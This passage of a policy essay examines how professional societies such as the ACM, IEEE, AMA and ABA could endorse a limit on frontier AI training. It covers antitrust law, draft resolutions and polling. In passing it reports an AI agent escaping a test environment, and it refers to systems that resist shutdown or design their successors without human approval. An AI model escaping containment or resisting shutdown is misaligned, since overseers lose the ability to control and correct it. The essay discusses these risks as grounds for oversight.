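The companies have reasonable defences. Public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a commitment to do anything, and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were appealing to the US government, which the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects. Altman's reply may be harder to defend. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work", which the plaintiffs could present as a sign that the companies meant to act without the government. Altman and Brockman's November plan for agreed limits would be easier to attack once companies had signed up to it.

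### Whether Congress should make an exception

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration took the same view. But according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the year's defence legislation.

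The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety's sake needed special protection, and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* on 17 November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could reassure companies that want to share test results, but it could not make a joint halt lawful.

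Companies and societies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for such work than the debate suggests.

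A society can send a proposed rule to the Justice Department without waiting for new guidelines and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to sue. One of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standards body could handle safety under existing law. Under a 2004 statute, judges must apply the rule of reason to standards bodies, and a body that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages, not triple. The IEEE could therefore write a standard for measuring capability with fairly low legal risk, provided it did not also tell companies when to stop.

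### Europe and Britain

European judges have been more willing to consider a profession's public purposes. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court found that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. A European society could defend a ban on some AI work in the same way, which Stevens would not have allowed. In 2023 the court narrowed this defence by ruling that it does not cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a company would argue that a halt was such an agreement. EU competition law also generally treats employees as part of their employer, so a rule that bound only employees might fall outside it.

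British law started from the same principles, but the Competition Act 1998 also lets a minister exempt an agreement by order for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let supermarkets coordinate supplies. A British government could use it to let AI companies slow down together, without a new act of Parliament. The British Computer Society and the Royal Society are charities, and may campaign for a change in the law if campaigning serves their charitable purposes and does not become all they do.

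## What a society would need before it endorsed a limit

By December 2026 no major professional society or national academy had asked, in its own name, for a cap or halt on frontier AI. Societies have backed comparable limits on other subjects. Three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, and psychologists voted to keep their members out of unlawful detention sites. The table compares the main bodies' positions on AI and what a campaign for limits would face in each. Its time estimates assume that sponsors start work in January 2027.

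| Body | Highest step on AI so far | Who decides | Can members force a vote? | Likely time to a decision on a limit | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Third, through its policy committees | A policy committee's leaders and ACM managers, or the Council | Yes, by petition | Weeks for a committee statement, most of a year for a ballot | Members and donors with ties to AI companies |
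| IEEE | Third, through IEEE-USA | IEEE-USA's board, or the Board of Directors for the whole IEEE | Not on a policy position | Several months, or years for a standard | Members' jobs in AI and chips, and members abroad |
| AAAI | None as an association | Its Executive Council | No known route | Months | Researchers' disagreement about the danger |
| British Computer Society | Third, with an official position against a pause | Its trustees | Possibly, at a general meeting | Months | Its own 2023 position |
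| AMA | Third, for medical AI | House of Delegates | No, but a state or specialty society can sponsor a resolution | Six months to two years | AI's benefits to patients |
| World Medical Association | Third, for medical AI | General Assembly of national associations | No | At least a year | A focus on patient care that many countries share |
| ABA | Third, for developers in general | House of Delegates | No, but members can submit a resolution | Seven months to a year or more | The rule that policies must serve one of its four goals |
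| US National Academies | None, only advice on monitoring | A study committee and its reviewers, the presidents, or members in session | Yes, at the Academy of Sciences' annual session | Spring 2027 for a members' resolution, about two years for a study | Dependence on federal money |
| Royal Society | None | Its president and Council | Untested | Months | Caution about questions that divide fellows |

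Six of the nine societies have reached the third step, support for enforceable duties, but most of these duties concern how people use AI in a hospital or a company. The ABA's 2023 resolution and IEEE-USA's statement of the same year come closest to addressing frontier development, because they apply to developers regardless of a system's purpose. Neither body consists mainly of AI researchers. AAAI, whose members know the technology best, has taken no position.

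Only the ACM and the National Academy of Sciences let ordinary members bring a limit to a vote without their leaders' permission. At other societies, a campaign has to persuade a board, a delegation or a sponsor. The quickest routes, such as a statement from an ACM policy committee, carry the least authority.

### A resolution and four ways to word it

Any of these routes needs a text. This one would reach the fourth step, support for a cap or conditional halt:

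> The Society urges governments to agree on and enforce a ban on training AI systems more capable than any released before 1 January 2027, until independent evaluators find that developers have reliable methods for keeping such systems under human control. The Society will review this position by 1 January 2029 and publish its reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it.

The text addresses governments because antitrust law protects requests made to them. It uses released models as the baseline because a company with a stronger unreleased model could otherwise claim a higher baseline. The condition concerns methods of control because evaluators cannot test a system that nobody may build. They could test the methods on permitted models, but success there might not carry over to stronger ones. The review date keeps the position from staying in place after the facts behind it have changed.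 The text does not specify how to measure capability, which would need a technical standard.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow more, because it forbids only systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A society that used that threshold instead would probably win more votes. But the ban would then matter only once a company came close to superintelligence, and the company would have a strong incentive to say that it was not there yet.

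A computing society could replace general capability with something its members know how to test:

> The ACM urges governments to ban the training of AI systems able to design and train their own successors without human approval, until independent tests using published methods show that developers can monitor, correct and shut down such systems. The ACM will help develop those tests and will review this position by 1 January 2029.

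This wording reduces the conflict with the ACM's promise of technology-neutral advice because it targets a dangerous ability rather than a class of product. The offer to develop tests gives members who work at AI companies a reason to vote yes. Opponents would ask how much human approval is enough, since a manager could sign off a thousand automated design decisions in one afternoon without properly reviewing them.

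A medical association would have to begin with injuries:

> Our AMA recognizes that medicine would have no adequate response to a pandemic or other mass-casualty event caused by an advanced AI system or by a person using one. Our AMA therefore supports a ban on training AI systems more capable than any released before 1 January 2027 until independent evaluators find that safeguards against such events are adequate. Our AMA also supports the continued medical use of systems already released.

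The opening sentence follows the AMA's 1981 declaration on nuclear war. Delegates could adopt that sentence alone and refer the rest for study. The condition concerns mass casualties because few physicians can judge whether engineers control a computer program. The final clause would reassure delegates who already use AI in their clinics, but not those who expect the next models to save lives.

For the bar, the ban would become a licence:

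> The American Bar Association urges Congress to prohibit anyone without a federal licence from training an AI system more capable than any released before 1 January 2027. An agency may grant a licence only if the applicant proves by clear and convincing evidence that the system will remain subject to human authority, oversight and control. The Association also urges that the law provide for public notice, written reasons and judicial review, and that the United States seek an international agreement to the same effect.

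The phrase "human authority, oversight and control" comes from the ABA's Resolution 604. American courts already use the "clear and convincing evidence" standard, which is stricter than the usual civil standard and looser than the criminal one. Delegates could debate who should bear the burden of proof without settling how likely a catastrophe is. The danger is that an agency under pressure from companies would grant licences routinely, making the cap a formality.

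An academy would start with a finding:

> There is currently no scientific consensus that anyone can reliably control AI systems substantially more capable than people. The Academy recommends that governments not permit the development of such systems until an independent scientific body reports that there is one.

To include the second sentence, a society would need a statement of task that allows policy advice, or a vote of its members. Without that sentence, the text would not be an endorsement at any step.

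### Which arguments lead to a limit

These versions rest on different arguments, and some of the arguments more naturally end in rules on use.

Engineers ask whether anyone has verified that a system does what its designers claim. Applied to AI, that habit produces audits, test standards and approval before release, all of which concern a finished product. It would lead a society to endorse a limit on development only if members also accepted that a system can be dangerous while its makers are still training or testing it. The escape of an OpenAI agent from a test environment in September 2026 made that danger easier to argue.

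When sponsors base their case for a limit on harm to health, its strength depends largely on which harm they choose. Wrong diagnoses and insurers' refusals lead to rules for clinics and insurance companies rather than limits on AI development. In August 2026, the AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. That distinction determines who may treat patients and would apply however capable the models became. The risk of an engineered pandemic is a reason for prevention, but that could still mean screening orders for synthetic DNA or restricting who may use a model, so the sponsors would have to show that such measures were not enough.

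Lawyers' concerns about accountability and human control support different policies. Accountability applies after harm occurs and leads to record-keeping, insurance and liability, so a company may build whatever it is prepared to answer for in court. Human control has to exist beforehand, and a requirement to prove it before training would limit development. A sponsor in the ABA should therefore base the case for a limit on Resolution 604's guideline on control and use its guideline on accountability as support.

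Endorsing a ban that lasts until scientists agree frontier AI is safe seems the most direct way for a society to support a limit, but the lack of consensus does not by itself justify the ban. Scientists seldom agree that a new technology is safe before companies start to develop it, and governments usually let them go ahead. A sponsor has to explain why AI should be an exception, and the best explanation is that a loss of control might be irreversible.

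Experts who doubt that anyone can control advanced AI may also dislike the language of catastrophe. The UN's scientific panel found in July 2026 that no method guaranteed control of AI agents. Two months later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026), the panel warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. These positions are consistent, and a resolution that described the missing evidence without predicting extinction could win votes from people who hold both.

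Mathematicians recently made an argument based on their own work. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration about the conflict between the technology industry and their field. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the medallists' objections would "not age well" because ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed.

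Five days later, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an emergency. They described a danger to "humanity and civilisation" and wanted the society to press that view on the government and the media. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that about 500 other mathematicians had endorsed the letter by mid-November. The declaration about mathematics attracted roughly thirteen times as many names as the letter. The medallists' fame must explain some of the gap, and the letter was addressed to only one national academy, but many more mathematicians were evidently ready to sign something about their own discipline.

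The Royal Society's response also focused on how one discipline should live with AI. On 29 October it held a conference, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, with about 300 people in the room and another 700 online. According to Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), the meeting addressed human understanding, publishing, professional recognition and the effect of automated proofs on research culture. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind, although Ben Green of Oxford, who had publicised their letter, was one of the conference's two conveners.

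Concern for livelihoods can draw members to a meeting, but it usually leads to rules on use, such as who may hold a licence or whose name goes on a proof. A cap on future models would leave in place the ones that already threaten members' work, and it would invite the charge of self-interest that physicians face. The fellows' letter made better use of professional experience by treating it as evidence. They wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from roughly the level of a strong student to solving open research questions. That is evidence about the pace of development, and it doesn't depend on a wish to protect mathematicians.

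### What the public says about a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public buy-in before a ban is lifted, and a society's board would want to know whether the public supports imposing one. American polls usually find a majority for some kind of limit, but its size depends heavily on which other answers the pollster offers.

The campaigners' own evidence comes from a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, defines superhuman AI for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that many researchers expected a rapid transition from expert-level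 to superhuman AI, perhaps within weeks, and they rated lists of benefits and risks. About 64 percent then said that such systems should never exist or should wait until they were safe and controllable. Thirty percent chose never, and about a third chose to wait, which is the position a society would be likely to adopt.

A second survey, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), questioned 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. The third concerned a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the results.

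| Poll | What respondents judged | For the limit | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% (never, or only once it is safe and controllable) | 16% (normal business, or as fast as possible) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% | 8% |
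| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same kind of ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred a ban (the fourth step) to no regulation by almost four to one, but preferred mandatory standards (the third step) to a ban by about three to one. A board could fairly cite the second result against a halt. But the standards in the question would require companies to stop their models from evading human control. If no company could meet that requirement for its next model, enforcing it would have the same effect as a ban. A society could therefore support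 a duty strict enough to halt any developer who cannot comply.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the prohibition, and the other two sponsors also work on policy, so polls from universities and news organisations are a useful check. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In late October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) described a study in which just over half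 of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. All of these polls are American, so the IEEE or the ACM would need evidence from other countries before claiming public support.

### Objections and replies

Opponents in most societies will say that frontier AI is outside the mission. The physicists who rejected Charles Schwartz's amendment in 1968 did so largely for this reason, and the objection is serious in societies whose members joined for journals and conferences. A computing society can answer it from its own code, which puts the public good at the centre of professional work. The medical and legal versions address it by covering only mass casualties and human control. The Future of Life Institute's poll also offers some support. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and companies fourth when asked who should determine whether and how to develop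 advanced AI. That helps an academy or AAAI more than the ABA, which is not a scientific organisation.

The societies closest to the technology have more difficulty with divided members, as AAAI's 2025 survey showed. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 52 percent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. They were a small part of the sample, and even more of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. This suggests that their opinions are less settled than the 52 percent figure implies.

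A society does not need unanimity to endorse a limit. Sponsors could propose in advance that a ballot count only if at least ten percent of members vote, as the American Sociological Association requires, and that a limit need 60 percent to pass. The psychologists' 2008 referendum, with 59 percent, would have failed. A high threshold makes a limit harder to pass, but it would also make the result harder for the losing side to dismiss as the work of a faction. The society could also publish the minority's reasons beside the resolution, which would be honest about the disagreement and useful to legislators.

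The fear of losing trust has some experimental support. In 2020 *Nature*, *Scientific American* and *The Lancet Oncology* endorsed Joe Biden for president (Springer Nature Communities, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*). Floyd Zhang, then at Stanford's business school, tested the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement in a preregistered online experiment with 4,260 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. About half the participants, chosen at random, were told of the endorsement (Semafor, *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired*, 2023). They saw a summary of the editorial, its headline and its first paragraph (Legal Insurrection, *Study Concludes Nature’s 2020 Endorsement of Biden Hurt Trust in Science*).

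Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. Their requests for its articles on vaccine efficacy were about 14 percentage points lower, a fall of 38 percent. Their trust in scientists in general also fell, though much less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, mostly by too little to rule out chance. Zhang found "little evidence" that the endorsement changed views about either candidate.

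*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) notes in its summary that the effects were larger among people who had thought *Nature* unlikely to endorse a candidate. If surprise contributes to the loss of trust, a statement on limits would be riskier for AAAI, which rarely takes positions, than for the ABA, which takes dozens every year.

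Studies of how the public views advocacy by individual scientists have had mixed results. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist, with versions ranging from reporting a finding to urging a policy. The scientist lost credibility only in the version that called for more nuclear power plants. In 2024, Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics and found that credibility fell as the academics' political posts moved further from neutral. A survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, which Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published in 2025, found that just over half wanted scientists to be more involved in policymaking. None of these studies tested a society's statement or was about AI.

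The closest analogy to *Nature*'s case would be a society that endorsed a party's candidate because of AI. A limit on frontier AI divides the parties much less than a candidate does. In the Data for Progress poll, 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported the pause and the ban. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84 percent of one party and 83 percent of the other wanted companies to show control first. Endorsing the Sanders–Casar bill by name would be riskier for a society than supporting a principle that legislators of either party could adopt, because people would associate the society with the bill's sponsors. The society's own members and the companies that support it may be the most likely to lose trust in it.

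Finally, opponents may say that a resolution would change nothing. Zhang's experiment partly supports them, since voters do not seem to follow scientific bodies' political advice. But the polls suggest that the public needs less persuading than legislators do, and legislators often need help drafting bills. As Common Dreams describes it, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban programs that can surpass human cognition *and* resist shutdown. If the text requires both, a company could argue that a superhuman system was legal if it had never resisted shutdown in tests. Engineers could explain why such tests prove little, and lawyers could rewrite the clause.

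A resolution can also influence other societies, as the National Academy of Sciences' 1982 vote did. A failed ballot, like Schwartz's, is worse than none, because leaders can cite the defeat against later proposals.

### Who would have to do the work

A campaign needs people inside the society who know its rules and can write a text that others will sponsor. Organisers could look for them first in the sections that co-sponsored Resolution 604 at the ABA, in a state society at the AMA, and in the AI subcommittee at the ACM. These groups can debate the proposal, collect objections and drop weak wording before it reaches people who want it to fail.

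Retired members may be readier to help than students and early-career members, and may have more time, although not every society lets them vote. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against only 41 percent of those aged 18 to 34. Younger members also have to worry about employers. Still, they will live longest with the results, and younger physicists helped push the American Physical Society into public affairs in the 1970s. Medical students and young lawyers have their own seats in the AMA's and ABA's houses of delegates.

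Organisers also have to decide what to do about members who work with AI companies. The fellows' letter, *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, states that none of its authors has any significant involvement with such companies. Excluding people with these ties made it hard to dismiss the letter as industry hype, one of the suspicions that Green (2026) wanted to answer in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. It also meant that Terence Tao, one of the most famous living mathematicians, could not sign, although he supported the letter, because he had collaborated with the industry.

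Employees of frontier companies could also sign a society's petition. *Pacing the Frontier* now has signatures from 1,386 of them, and if one in five were voting members of the ACM, they could supply 277 of the 600 signatures that a petition might need. Others could appear as witnesses. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, several researchers publicly agreed about the danger, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten percent. A committee considering a limit on future models would need to hear that distinction and ask how anyone arrives at such an estimate.

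Societies can share the work and the risk of criticism. If the National Academy of Sciences found at its spring session that nobody had a proven method of control, sponsors at the ABA could cite the finding in their report for the summer meeting, so lawyers would not have to judge the science. Several societies could also adopt their versions in the same season, so that officials or companies who objected could not single one out. Unions that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* could lend staff and experience, but a society worried about its neutrality might prefer not to be associated with them.

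All this costs money, mostly for legal advice, staff time and a survey of members. The Future of Life Institute, which started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, could easily afford it, but opponents would make the funder the subject of the debate. The best source would be a foundation with no position on AI, followed by members' contributions.

The survey should come first. With 400 replies from a random sample, sponsors could estimate support for a limit to within about five percentage points and learn why opponents object. If most members preferred mandatory standards, as American voters do, the sponsors could propose strict standards and save the ban for a later meeting.
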